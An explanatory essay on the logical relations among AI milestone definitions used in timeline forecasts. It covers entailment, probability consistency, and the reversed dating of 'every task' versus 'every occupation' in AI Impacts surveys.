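# Which AI Milestone Definitions Require Which Others: Logical Relations Among the Definitions Used in Timeline Forecasts

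## What it means for one AI milestone to require another

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually estimate when a milestone will first be reached. A milestone is a described state of AI or of the world, such as "machines can do every task better than people" or "a machine passes a Turing test". One milestone can logically require another, meaning that the first cannot be met unless the second is too. A consistent forecaster must then date the more demanding milestone no earlier than the one it requires.

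Published forecasts do not always look consistent in this way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that researchers in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming human workers at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These dates seem to conflict, because a machine able to do every task should be able to do every job. Whether they do depends on the exact wording of the questions, and on logic and probability.

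### Who makes the forecasts, and in what form

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues four times since 2016. The 2023 round drew 2,778 responses. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026.

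Other forecasters are not AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone may enter a forecast, and the site combines the entries. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic about 2030; 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then.

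Surveys attach a probability to a forecast date because the date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The median respondent in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These are two points on a rising curve that gives the probability, for each year, that the milestone has arrived by then. The median date is the year in which the curve reaches 50%.

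AI Impacts obtains such points in two ways. Half of the respondents receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the 50% point for "every task" lay 17 years ahead with fixed probabilities and 34 years ahead with fixed years, though ideally both formats would give the same curve. Forecast dates for two milestones are therefore comparable only if the forecasters gave both in the same format.

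### Kinds of milestone

The main kinds in use are these:

- Single tasks: AI can do one named thing, such as fold laundry or build a payment-processing website.
- Every task: in the AI Impacts surveys this is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Every occupation: full automation of labor (FAOL), reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
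- Most work: AI can do most professions, or most economically valuable work, about as well as people. Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" belongs here, despite the shared name.
- Non-physical work: AI outperforms professionals at the parts of their jobs that need no body.
- Turing tests: judges who converse with a machine and a human cannot reliably tell which is which.
- Automated research: AI carries out all or nearly all of the work of developing further AI.
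- Transformative AI: AI changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Superintelligence: AI greatly exceeds human performance, over a range of domains that differs between definitions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dates a forecaster may be predicting for any milestone: when a capability first exists, when ordinary products and workflows use it, and when it measurably affects society. These dates can be decades apart.

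### Entailment, and how to test for it

Milestone A entails milestone B when every possible situation that meets the definition of A also meets the definition of B. To test a claimed entailment, one can try to describe a coherent situation in which A is met and B is not. Such a situation disproves the claim even if it is unlikely, because the claim covers every possible situation.

"Every occupation is fully automatable" (A) entails "the occupation of surgeon is fully automatable" (B), provided "fully automatable" means the same in both. A counterexample would be a world in which machines could take over every occupation but not surgery, which is a contradiction because surgery is an occupation. B does not entail A, because machines might be able to take over surgery but not shoe sales.

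The test is useful for pairs whose relation is less clear. The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey include two about Atari video games. One is to play all the games better than professional game testers, and the other is to beat novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of play. Neither milestone entails the other, so a forecaster may put either one first. The first sounds far harder because it involves more games and better opponents, but a system that needs a thousand hours of practice on each game before it beats every professional would meet the first and fail the second, which allows only 20 minutes. A system that can beat novices at half of the games after 20 minutes but never masters the rest would meet only the second.

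Failure to think of a counterexample is weak evidence that A entails B, because one may exist that nobody has thought of. Establishing the entailment requires deriving each condition in B's definition from the definition of A.

### What entailment implies for dates

Suppose A entails B, and write T(A) and T(B) for the times at which they first arrive. At the moment T(A) the world satisfies the definition of A, so it also satisfies the definition of B. B has therefore arrived by then, possibly at that very moment and possibly long before:

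T(B) ≤ T(A).

This holds in every possible future. Any future in which A has arrived by 2040 is thus also one in which B has arrived by 2040, and so for every year t

P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t).

When A entails B, B's curve is never below A's, so it reaches 50% no later than A's does. B's median date is therefore no later than A's, and the same is true of the 10% and 90% dates. The dates for A and B can be equal.

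A forecaster who breaks the rule can accept bets that look fair to her but are certain to lose money. Suppose A requires B, and she gives A a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 but B only 30%. By her own forecast, 40 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A arrives by 2040, and 30 cents is a fair price for the same kind of ticket on B. She buys the A ticket and sells the B ticket, which leaves her 10 cents down. If A arrives by 2040, B has arrived too, so she collects a dollar on one ticket and pays a dollar on the other. If neither arrives, neither ticket pays. She loses 10 cents in both cases. If only B arrives, she owes a further dollar and loses $1.10.

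Some milestones may never arrive. The reasoning survives if "never" counts as later than every year. Here is a consistent forecaster who thinks that A entails B and sees three ways things could go:

| Chance of this future | B arrives | A arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2035 | 2040 |
| 50% | 2070 | never |
| 20% | never | never |

Her probability for B is 30% by 2040 and 80% by 2070. Her probability for A is also 30% by 2040, but it never rises after that. B's median date is 2070. A has no median date because its probability never reaches 50%, and this is also consistent with the rule.

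### Forecasts from many people

Headline dates combine hundreds of forecasts, and taking the mean or median preserves the order of the probabilities. If every forecaster gives A by year t no more probability than B by year t, then the sum of the probabilities, and therefore the mean, is no higher for A than for B. The same holds for the median. If the median probability for A is m, at least half of the forecasters gave A a probability of m or more. Those forecasters also gave B at least m, so the median for B is at least m. The rule also holds for yes-or-no surveys, because everyone who expects A by 2030 should also expect B by 2030.

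Both arguments rest on the assumption that the same people answered about A and B, but often different people did. AI Impacts gives most questions to a random fraction of its respondents, so the "every task" answers came from 1,714 people and the "every occupation" answers from 774. Random groups should agree apart from sampling error, so a small reversal between two groups could be sampling error alone. A large reversal needs an explanation, but it does not show that any individual was inconsistent.

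AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods applies this reasoning to a related case. One random group of respondents gave the probability that AI advances will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and another gave the probability that this will happen within the next 100 years. According to the *FAQ*, if the chance is 5% within a century, it is presumably at least 5% for all time. The answers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fit this, with a mean of 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it. But a third group was asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. On the natural reading, this is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it should be no more probable than the outcome in general. Yet the mean was 19.4%, and the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the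 general question. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, but quite possibly naming a mechanism also raised the answers by making the outcome easier to picture. Respondents may therefore give answers that violate the inequality, even though consistent answers would satisfy it.

The method of combining answers also matters, and can move a date by decades. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve from the gamma family (a standard family of probability distributions) to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so even a respondent who thinks a milestone may never arrive gets a curve on which it almost surely does. Two fitted curves can also cross, especially in the earliest years, even when the answers behind them were in the right order. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pooled the answers on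 tasks with those on occupations, used more flexible curves and took medians instead of means. This gave a 50% year of 2073, which should not be compared with a date for either milestone alone because it combines answers about both.

### Definitions, assumptions and expectations

People say that one milestone "comes before" another for different reasons. In the surgeon example, the reason was entailment by definition. The wording alone establishes that one milestone requires the other, so anyone who gives the more demanding milestone the higher probability has made a mistake.

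In other cases, one milestone requires another only if we add a claim about the world, called a bridging assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. (The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030.) The definition of that milestone does not require 80% success at one-hour tasks. A model that finishes day-long projects but fails at short ones would be strange, but not logically impossible. The requirement holds if we assume that success rates do not rise with task length.

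A forecaster can doubt such an assumption, and the doubt limits how far her numbers may depart from the usual order. Whenever A has arrived and the assumption is true, B has arrived. Hence

P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t) + P(the assumption is false).

Someone who gives A a 50% chance of happening by 2040 and B a 35% chance must therefore think there is at least a 15% chance that the assumption is false. If she also thinks the assumption is almost certainly true, her probabilities are inconsistent.

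Some milestones are linked only by forecasters' expectations. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, because they thought the novel would be easier. The definition of the theorem milestone doesn't involve writing a novel, and no modest assumption connects the two. If theorems come first, the researchers' forecast will have been wrong, but someone could have predicted that order without contradicting themselves.

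### Forecasts made under different conditions

The inequality compares two probabilities from the same forecaster under the same conditions. Survey questions often have their own conditions. AI Impacts told respondents forecasting "every task" to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, but did not ask this of those forecasting "every occupation".

Suppose that A entails B and that a forecaster gives each a 50% chance by some year if science is not disrupted. She also thinks disruption has a 40% chance and would rule out both, so her unconditional probability for B is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If she is asked about A with the condition and B without it, she will answer 50% and 30%. A gets the higher probability even though it requires more, but her answers are consistent because only the first assumes that science is not disrupted. If both questions were asked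 the same way, A would no longer get the higher probability, since she would answer 50% for each with the condition or 30% for each without it.

A weaker limit still holds when the conditions differ. The unconditional probability of B must be at least the chance of undisrupted science times the probability of A given undisrupted science, which here is again 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. An answer of 10% for B would have been inconsistent unless she thought the chance of undisrupted science was at most 20%.

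In other questions, the forecast period begins at a milestone instead of today. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to estimate the chance that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Converting either probability into a forecast for a calendar date requires a date for HLMI.

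The condition "if it happens at all" causes the most confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If one person held these views, her overall probability would be 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, so her unconditional median date would fall between those years.

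Dates of this kind can reverse the order of two milestones. The forecaster in the table above expects A in 2040, if it ever arrives. Given that B arrives, she assigns a probability of 30 in 80 to 2035 and the rest to 2070. Her median for B is therefore 2070, thirty years later than her date for A, although A cannot arrive without B. The order reverses because A arrives only in the fast future, while B also arrives in the slow one.

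## Comparing two definitions clause by clause

A milestone definition usually combines several conditions in one sentence, and two definitions can differ on any of them. Comparing the definitions one condition at a time shows where, if anywhere, one fails to entail the other.

### The parts of a definition

Most definitions settle some or all of these points:

- Range: which tasks or jobs count. This may be everything people are paid to do, an official list of occupations, or only work that needs no body.
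- Share: how much of the range the machines must cover, such as "every", "almost every", "most" or 95%.
- Human standard: whom the machines must match or beat, such as a typical person, the median worker paid to do the job, an expert, or the best human alive.
- Cost: what the machines may cost, in money or relative to a human worker.
- Training and help: how long a machine may take to learn the work, and whether people may assist it.
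- Number of systems: whether one system must do everything or many specialized ones may divide the work.
- Feasibility or deployment: whether it is enough that someone could build the systems, or whether people must be using them.

When a definition sets no limit on something, any value is allowed. Without a cost clause, a machine that costs ten billion dollars a year to run can be "human-level". AI Impacts (2014) used this case to separate two common meanings of the term: AI that can do what a human does at any cost, and AI that can replace a human at the price of human labor.

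Other omissions are harder to interpret, such as which human "human-level" refers to. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that companies' definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average over humanity. These definitions also differ on whether machines must match people or outperform them. Microsoft says AGI is often seen as the point at which AI can "match human performance at all tasks", while OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine exactly as good as people at everything would outperform nobody, so it would satisfy Microsoft's wording but not OpenAI's, even though Microsoft's "all" sounds more demanding.

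Even "as good as a human" is ambiguous without a measure. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. They meet the human standard if the measure is what customers choose, but not if it is the quality of the cut.

### The comparison rule

Suppose definitions A and B use the same list of jobs. If A is at least as demanding as B in every clause, A entails B. Any world that satisfies A contains a system that does A's required share of the jobs to A's standard, within A's limits on cost and training. B requires no larger share and no higher standard, and its limits are no tighter, so the same system satisfies B.

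With s for the required share, h for the human standard, c for the highest cost allowed and t for the longest training allowed, A entails B whenever

s(A) ≥ s(B), h(A) ≥ h(B), c(A) ≤ c(B) and t(A) ≤ t(B).

The last two signs point the other way because a generous allowance makes a definition easier to meet. For the remaining parts, "one system" is stricter than "systems collectively", and "in use" is stricter than "could be built".

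If definition A is stricter than definition B on one clause and B is stricter on another, neither entails the other unless a further fact links the clauses. A world whose best systems only just satisfy A is a counterexample to A entailing B, because those systems fail B on the clause where B is stricter.

### Two definitions that do not require each other

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser wrote a short study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. He complained that forecasters rarely specify which capability they are predicting and proposed a more precise version of Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence". He also sketched a variant for people mainly interested in the job market.

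| Part | General version | Job-market version | Which is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occupations | 95% | 70% | General |
| Human standard | Median worker in the job | Median worker in the job | Equal |
| Training allowed | 6 months | 12 months | General |
| Cost allowed | 10,000 times the worker's | The worker's | Job-market |

Suppose a system learns 97% of occupations in four months but costs 500 times as much as the workers it could replace, and nothing cheaper exists. For a job that costs an employer $60,000 a year, the system costs $30 million, far below the general version's limit of $600 million. The system meets the general version but not the job-market version, because no machine does any job at human cost.

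Now suppose a system costs half as much as a worker and learns 75% of occupations in ten months, but no machine can do the other 25% at any price. This satisfies the job-market version but not the general one. A forecaster can therefore put either milestone first without contradiction.

The general version would require the job-market version if we assumed that any technology able to do 95% of occupations at up to 10,000 times human cost can also do 70% of them at human cost. AI Impacts offers limited support for this assumption. It observed that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests that costs would soon fall to human level. But it also warned that some do, and that an early system might be much slower than a person, so the delay is hard to estimate. If there is any delay, the general version doesn't require the job-market version, but a known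 delay still limits how far apart their dates can be. If costs halve every year, a system that starts at 10,000 times human cost reaches human cost in a little over 13 years, so the job-market version arrives at most that long after the general one.

The reverse requirement holds only if extra money would always turn a system that can do 70% of occupations into one that can do 95% and learns them in half the time. That assumption is less plausible, because the remaining occupations may need abilities that nobody knows how to build.

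### When the lists differ

Muehlhauser suggested another definition for people worried about losing control of AI. It covers only selected occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis. The machine must perform as well as the 90th-percentile worker after one month of training, regardless of cost.

The comparison rule assumed that both definitions use the same list of occupations, but here the lists differ. When a definition covers every job on its list, adding jobs makes it more demanding, because a machine that can do every job on the longer list can do every job on the shorter one. This does not hold for percentages. A machine could meet a 95% threshold on a list of 800 occupations while failing at 40, and those 40 could include AI research and computer security. Even if the general version used the 90th percentile and one month's training, it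 would not require the version about selected occupations.

We can calculate how much a percentage of a whole list guarantees about part of it. Suppose machines cover a share s of the list, and the part we care about makes up a fraction m. In the worst case, all the jobs they cannot do are in that part. As long as the part is at least as large as the uncovered remainder, the machines must cover at least

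1 − (1 − s)/m

of it. If s is 95%, they must cover at least 90% of any half of the list and 50% of any tenth. They may cover none of a given twentieth.

Muehlhauser expected many such thresholds to be reached in quick succession. He argued that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation required, it will probably be vastly better than people at many others. He made an exception for the case where the abilities most relevant to AI improving itself come last. If he is right, the choice of threshold will matter less in practice, but that would not determine which threshold comes first.

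### Thresholds that nest

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked about milestones that mostly come in a guaranteed order. It surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 people completed the questionnaire. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI systems to do a given percentage of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical human. The survey defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. For the two higher percentages, it asked both about AI systems working collectively and about a single "broadly capable" system. The table gives the median number of years until a 50% chance of each milestone.

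| Share of human tasks | Systems collectively | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but their definitions are still a good example of nesting. Doing 99% of the tasks entails doing 90%, and doing 90% entails doing 50%, because the task list and the standard stay the same. If one system does 90%, then AI systems collectively do 90% too. A consistent forecaster's dates therefore never get earlier down or to the right in the table. The medians follow this order, which allows the tie at 99%.

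One system doing 90% of tasks and many systems together doing 99% are milestones that could be reached in either order. Thousands of specialized programs could together cover 99% of tasks even if each did only a tiny share. One system could also do 93% while no system could do the rest. The respondents expected the single system first, in 32.5 years compared with 50 for the many systems, but the opposite order would have been just as consistent.

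Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about a single system doing 50% of tasks because they could not envision a broadly capable system that could do only half of them. This is a bridging assumption, since the definition does not rule out such a system.

The mean wait for 90% was 65 years for systems collectively and 61 years for one broad system, which reverses the guaranteed order. Some respondents may have been inconsistent, but the averaging could also have caused the reversal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated answers above 5,000 years as "never" and appear to have left them out of the averages. Someone who answered 4,000 years for systems collectively and 6,000 for one system would be consistent, yet only the 4,000 would count. Among about 150 answers, it would raise the collective mean by roughly 27 years. Averaging probabilities instead of years avoids this problem.

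### One name for several definitions

Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid associating their survey with any existing camp. They defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition requires a single system and sets no limit on cost or training. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. The complaint was reasonable, because a typical human cannot perform surgery. Read literally, the definition counts a machine as good enough at surgery if it operates as well as someone with no surgical training, though Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon.

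*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) removed this ambiguity in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. The abstract describes machines that can do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently", but the survey asked more precisely when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each task in 2019. The relevant tasks were those in the Occupational Information Network, a US government database of what each occupation involves. Respondents had to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service.

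Zhang and colleagues define "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as machines being able to do more than 90% of tasks, whereas Müller and Bostrom's HLMI requires a single system that can carry out most professions. Neither definition entails the other, although the 90% threshold sounds stronger. Specialized programs could together do more than 90% of tasks without any single system being able to carry out most professions. Conversely, one system might carry out 60% of professions while machines still cannot do 90% of tasks.

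The same survey also used HLMI in the AI Impacts sense. Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had taken AI Impacts' 2016 survey and repeated its question about unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than "more than 90% of tasks" on share and on cost, so it comes close to entailing the newer one. Two small gaps remain:

- The newer definition fixes the human standard in 2019. If people lose skills once machines take over their work, machines could beat the workers of 2050 without reaching the level of 2019.
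- The older definition ignores every aspect of a task in which being human is intrinsically an advantage, and the newer one ignores only tasks restricted to humans. If being human gives people the edge in 10% of the remaining tasks, machines could meet the older definition and fail the newer.

With the assumption that neither happens, the older definition requires the newer one.

The forecasts fit that order. The 50% date was 2060 for the newer definition and 2076 for the older, although the 2076 figure came from a separate group of only 49 people. In 2016, researchers had given a 50% date of 2058 for the older definition, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from the similar date of 2060 that opinion was stable. But the 2060 date was for the newer definition, which is easier to satisfy. If opinion had not changed, the date should have moved earlier, unless respondents thought that the last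 10% of tasks and the cost condition would add almost no time. Researchers may have become more cautious, or they may have paid little attention to the wording.

Zhang and colleagues paid more attention to wording when comparing forecasts of narrower milestones. The 2016 survey had asked when each would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. Because achievement requires feasibility, a 2019 date earlier than the 2016 one implies a real change of opinion, apart from sampling error. A later date might only reflect an expected delay between feasibility and public achievement. The 2019 date was earlier for 13 of 18 milestones, including writing a bestselling novel, which moved from 2059 to 2034.

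Respondents' backgrounds can affect forecast dates as much as definitions do. Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed new groups using Müller and Bostrom's definition of "HLMI". The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among readers of a news article. Among Müller and Bostrom's own respondents, it was 2040. Different dates in two surveys therefore don't by themselves show that one used a harder definition.

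### What "most" and "90%" count

In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should have said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. These can come apart, as in this imaginary economy with a hundred occupations:

| | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large occupations | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Ninety small occupations | 90% | 40% | 60% |

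Machines that can do only the ninety small occupations can do most occupations, and most work measured by wages, but not most workers' jobs. So "90% of occupations" does not entail "70% of jobs" if the second percentage counts workers. It would if the largest tenth of occupations employed at most 30% of workers, but real economies have a few huge occupations, so they probably don't meet this condition.

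Writers sometimes swap these units without noticing. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study put 47% of US work at high risk of automation. Walsh reports this as 47% of total employment, while *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports it as 47% of occupations. The 2026 paper also describes later work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who accounted for the variety of tasks within each occupation and got high-risk estimates of only 9–14% across OECD countries.

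Counting tasks raises the same problem, because some take all day and others take minutes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how US workers divide their time, using government data on how often people do each task and language models' judgments of which tasks take longer. An earlier method, which gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, rates 44% of a massage therapist's tasks as "exposed" to AI, meaning that language models could help with them. These tasks, which include planning treatments and keeping records, take up only 16% of working time. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the 25 entries on the list of most exposed occupations. Exposure is a weaker condition than a machine doing the task alone, but the same difference between tasks and hours can affect milestones. Machines could do more than 90% of the tasks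 on a list and still leave people with far more than 10% of the hours.

Lists of work also change over time. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can handle. As AI improves, the requests it can handle disappear from the list, so the share stays near zero no matter how capable AI becomes. Job descriptions may shift in the same way toward whatever machines cannot yet do, so machines that can do 90% of the tasks people were paid for in 2019 might be unable to do 70% of the tasks people are paid for in 2040. A cost limit tied to human wages also changes when wages change.

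## All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts asked two questions with almost the same wording, one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one about full automation of labor (FAOL). The answers gave a date of 2047 for HLMI, which covers "every task", and 2116 for FAOL, which covers "every occupation". The table compares the definitions as Grace and colleagues give them.

| Part | HLMI | FAOL |
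|---|---|---|
| Range and standard | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", where "it" is an occupation |
| Exemption clause | "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous" | "Ignore aspects of occupations for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous" |
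| Feasibility | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | "Think feasibility, not adoption" |
| When it arrives | When the first row is true | "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" |
| Condition on the forecast | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | None |

Both exemption clauses give the same example, being accepted as a jury member. The short definitions on AI Impacts' wiki leave out the exemption and the reminder about feasibility, so they are a poor guide to what respondents read.

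The HLMI and FAOL definitions differ in substance only in that HLMI refers to tasks and FAOL to occupations. "Could be built" requires no more than "can", and the condition about disruption affects the forecast but not the milestone. The exemptions also match, as long as any aspect of a task is also an aspect of the occupation that includes it. HLMI therefore entails FAOL if machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

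### Whether an occupation is a task

On a broad reading, a task is anything a person can set out to do, including working as a surgeon for thirty years. Every occupation is then a large task, and HLMI directly entails FAOL. The FAOL definition supports this reading, because its last sentence refers to an occupation as "the task". Grace and colleagues consider it natural to see occupations as complex tasks, as made up of tasks, or as closely connected with one of these, so they conclude that reaching HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

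Labor economists usually mean something much smaller by "task". *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) took tasks from the US government's occupational database, kept those for which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and collected ratings of how well models did them. The ratings covered 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would complete several hundred tasks of this size. She would also decide which to do next, remember what a client told her months earlier, and notice when finished work no longer fits the rest.

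On this narrow reading, an occupation combines tasks and may also include things that are not on any list of tasks. HLMI then requires FAOL only if we assume that machines that beat people at each task in a job also beat them at the job as a whole.

### When the tasks don't add up to the job

Suppose an insurance adjuster's job consists of inspecting damaged cars and settling the claims. The table gives the costs per claim.

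| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the car | $4 | $7 |
| Settling the claim | $5 | $8 |
| Joining the two | $8 | $0 |
| Whole job | $17 | $15 |

The machines do the two tasks for $9 and the human does them for $15. But the adjuster who settles the claim has already seen the car, whereas the inspection machine's findings need converting, checking and passing on, which costs another $8. The machines therefore cost $17 for the whole job, more than the human, even though they are cheaper at each task. In general, they are cheaper at the job only if the extra cost of joining the tasks is less than what they save on them, which here is $6.

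Variety can have the same effect. A village handyman might do 50 kinds of repair, each 40 times a year, at $30 a repair, for a total of $60,000 a year. For each kind of repair, there might be a machine that costs $10,000 a year and can do 2,000 repairs in that time. In a city that keeps it busy, the machine costs $5 a repair, far less than the handyman charges. But the village would need all 50 machines, which would cost $500,000 a year and be idle most of the time.

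Doing each task better in isolation may not mean doing the whole job better either. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A machine gets each step right 97% of the time and a human 95%. If neither catches any mistakes, the machine completes 74% of jobs correctly and the human 60%. But a human who does all ten steps may notice her earlier mistakes. If she catches and repairs half of them, she in effect gets each step right 97.5% of the time and completes 78% of jobs correctly, more than the machine.

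A defender of the entailment can reply that the combination, "inspect the car and settle the claim", is itself a task. A human does it for $15 and the machines for $17, so machines cannot yet do every task more cheaply, and HLMI has not arrived. It is better to count the combination as a task than to count the joining separately. The adjuster joins her two tasks at no cost, which no machine can beat, so HLMI could never arrive if joining were a separate task. The same reply works for the handyman's round and the ten-step job. Whatever the machines lack is something people do at work, so a broad enough reading of "task" includes it.

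HLMI therefore entails FAOL on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading the entailment requires a further assumption that a forecaster may reasonably doubt.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes two ways researchers have estimated how many jobs machines could take over. Some asked AI experts whether machines could take over whole occupations. Others rated individual tasks and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to more important tasks. The review criticizes the whole-occupation approach because a yes-or-no answer hides partial automation and because tasks within an occupation vary. But weighted scores leave out the extra work of joining tasks. An occupation whose tasks all score 100% automatically scores 100%, so this method relies on the bridging assumption.

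### Why every occupation does not require every task

FAOL does not entail HLMI, because machines can do a whole occupation more cheaply than humans even when humans do one of its tasks more cheaply. Suppose an occupation has two tasks. The first costs $1 by machine and $10 by human, and the second costs $6 by machine and $5 by human. The whole job costs $7 by machine and $15 by human, so the occupation is fully automatable. If every occupation were like this, FAOL would have arrived but HLMI would not. People could still have paid work after FAOL, because using a machine for the first task and a human for the second would cost only $6.

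The counterexample fails if some people do only the second task for a living, because humans would then be cheaper in that occupation and FAOL would not have arrived. FAOL therefore comes close to requiring HLMI if every task is somebody's whole occupation. This is false in the present economy. For example, many people refill the office printer as part of their job, but probably nobody does only that for a living.

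Some tasks do not belong to any occupation. One of the 39 tasks in the AI Impacts survey, for example, is to win the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Machines that could take over every occupation, including that of professional mathematician, might still fail to win it. This would be strange, but a timed contest demands different skills. HLMI may not cover such tasks, because the phrase "than human workers" in its definition could restrict it to paid work. If HLMI does cover them, it is more demanding, but this does not prevent it from entailing FAOL.

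Occupations can also disappear without being automated. For example, a vaccine may leave nurses on a particular ward with no patients. Suppose there are 800 occupations today, machines learn to do 790 of them, and the other ten vanish because nobody needs the work. FAOL has then arrived if "all occupations" means those that exist at the time, but not if it means today's occupations. The work of the lost occupations may still be a task that people would do better than machines, in which case HLMI has not arrived on either interpretation.

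### The surveys reverse the order

If respondents read "task" broadly and answered consistently, they would date FAOL no later than HLMI. All four AI Impacts surveys have found a later date for FAOL than for HLMI.

| Year of answers | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
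| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues report the dates for the first three surveys, and AI Impacts lists the numbers of respondents. The dates for the newest survey come from Portfolio, which reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and excluded people it had invited by mistake. For the 2022 survey, Portfolio and Grace's first report on it (Grace 2022) both give an HLMI date of 2059.

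Sampling error is very unlikely to explain why the same order appeared in four surveys. But the two questions went to different people, so no respondent had to explain how both dates could be right.

The size of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is less certain than its direction. The fixed-years questions about FAOL go no further than 50 years ahead, but the 50% date in 2023 was 93 years ahead. For many respondents, that date therefore depends on the curve that AI Impacts fitted to their answers. This may be partly why the FAOL dates vary so much across surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

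The reversal also appears in the answers themselves, before any curve fitting. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts gives the median answers from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

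FAOL is later in both formats. Someone who held the median views in the last row, under the same conditions for both milestones, would have to give at least a 40% chance to a future in which machines can do every task within 40 years but still cannot do some occupation ten years after that. This future is impossible on the broad reading but possible on the narrow one. On the narrow reading, the person's answers are consistent if they have that much doubt that machines able to do every task could also do every occupation.

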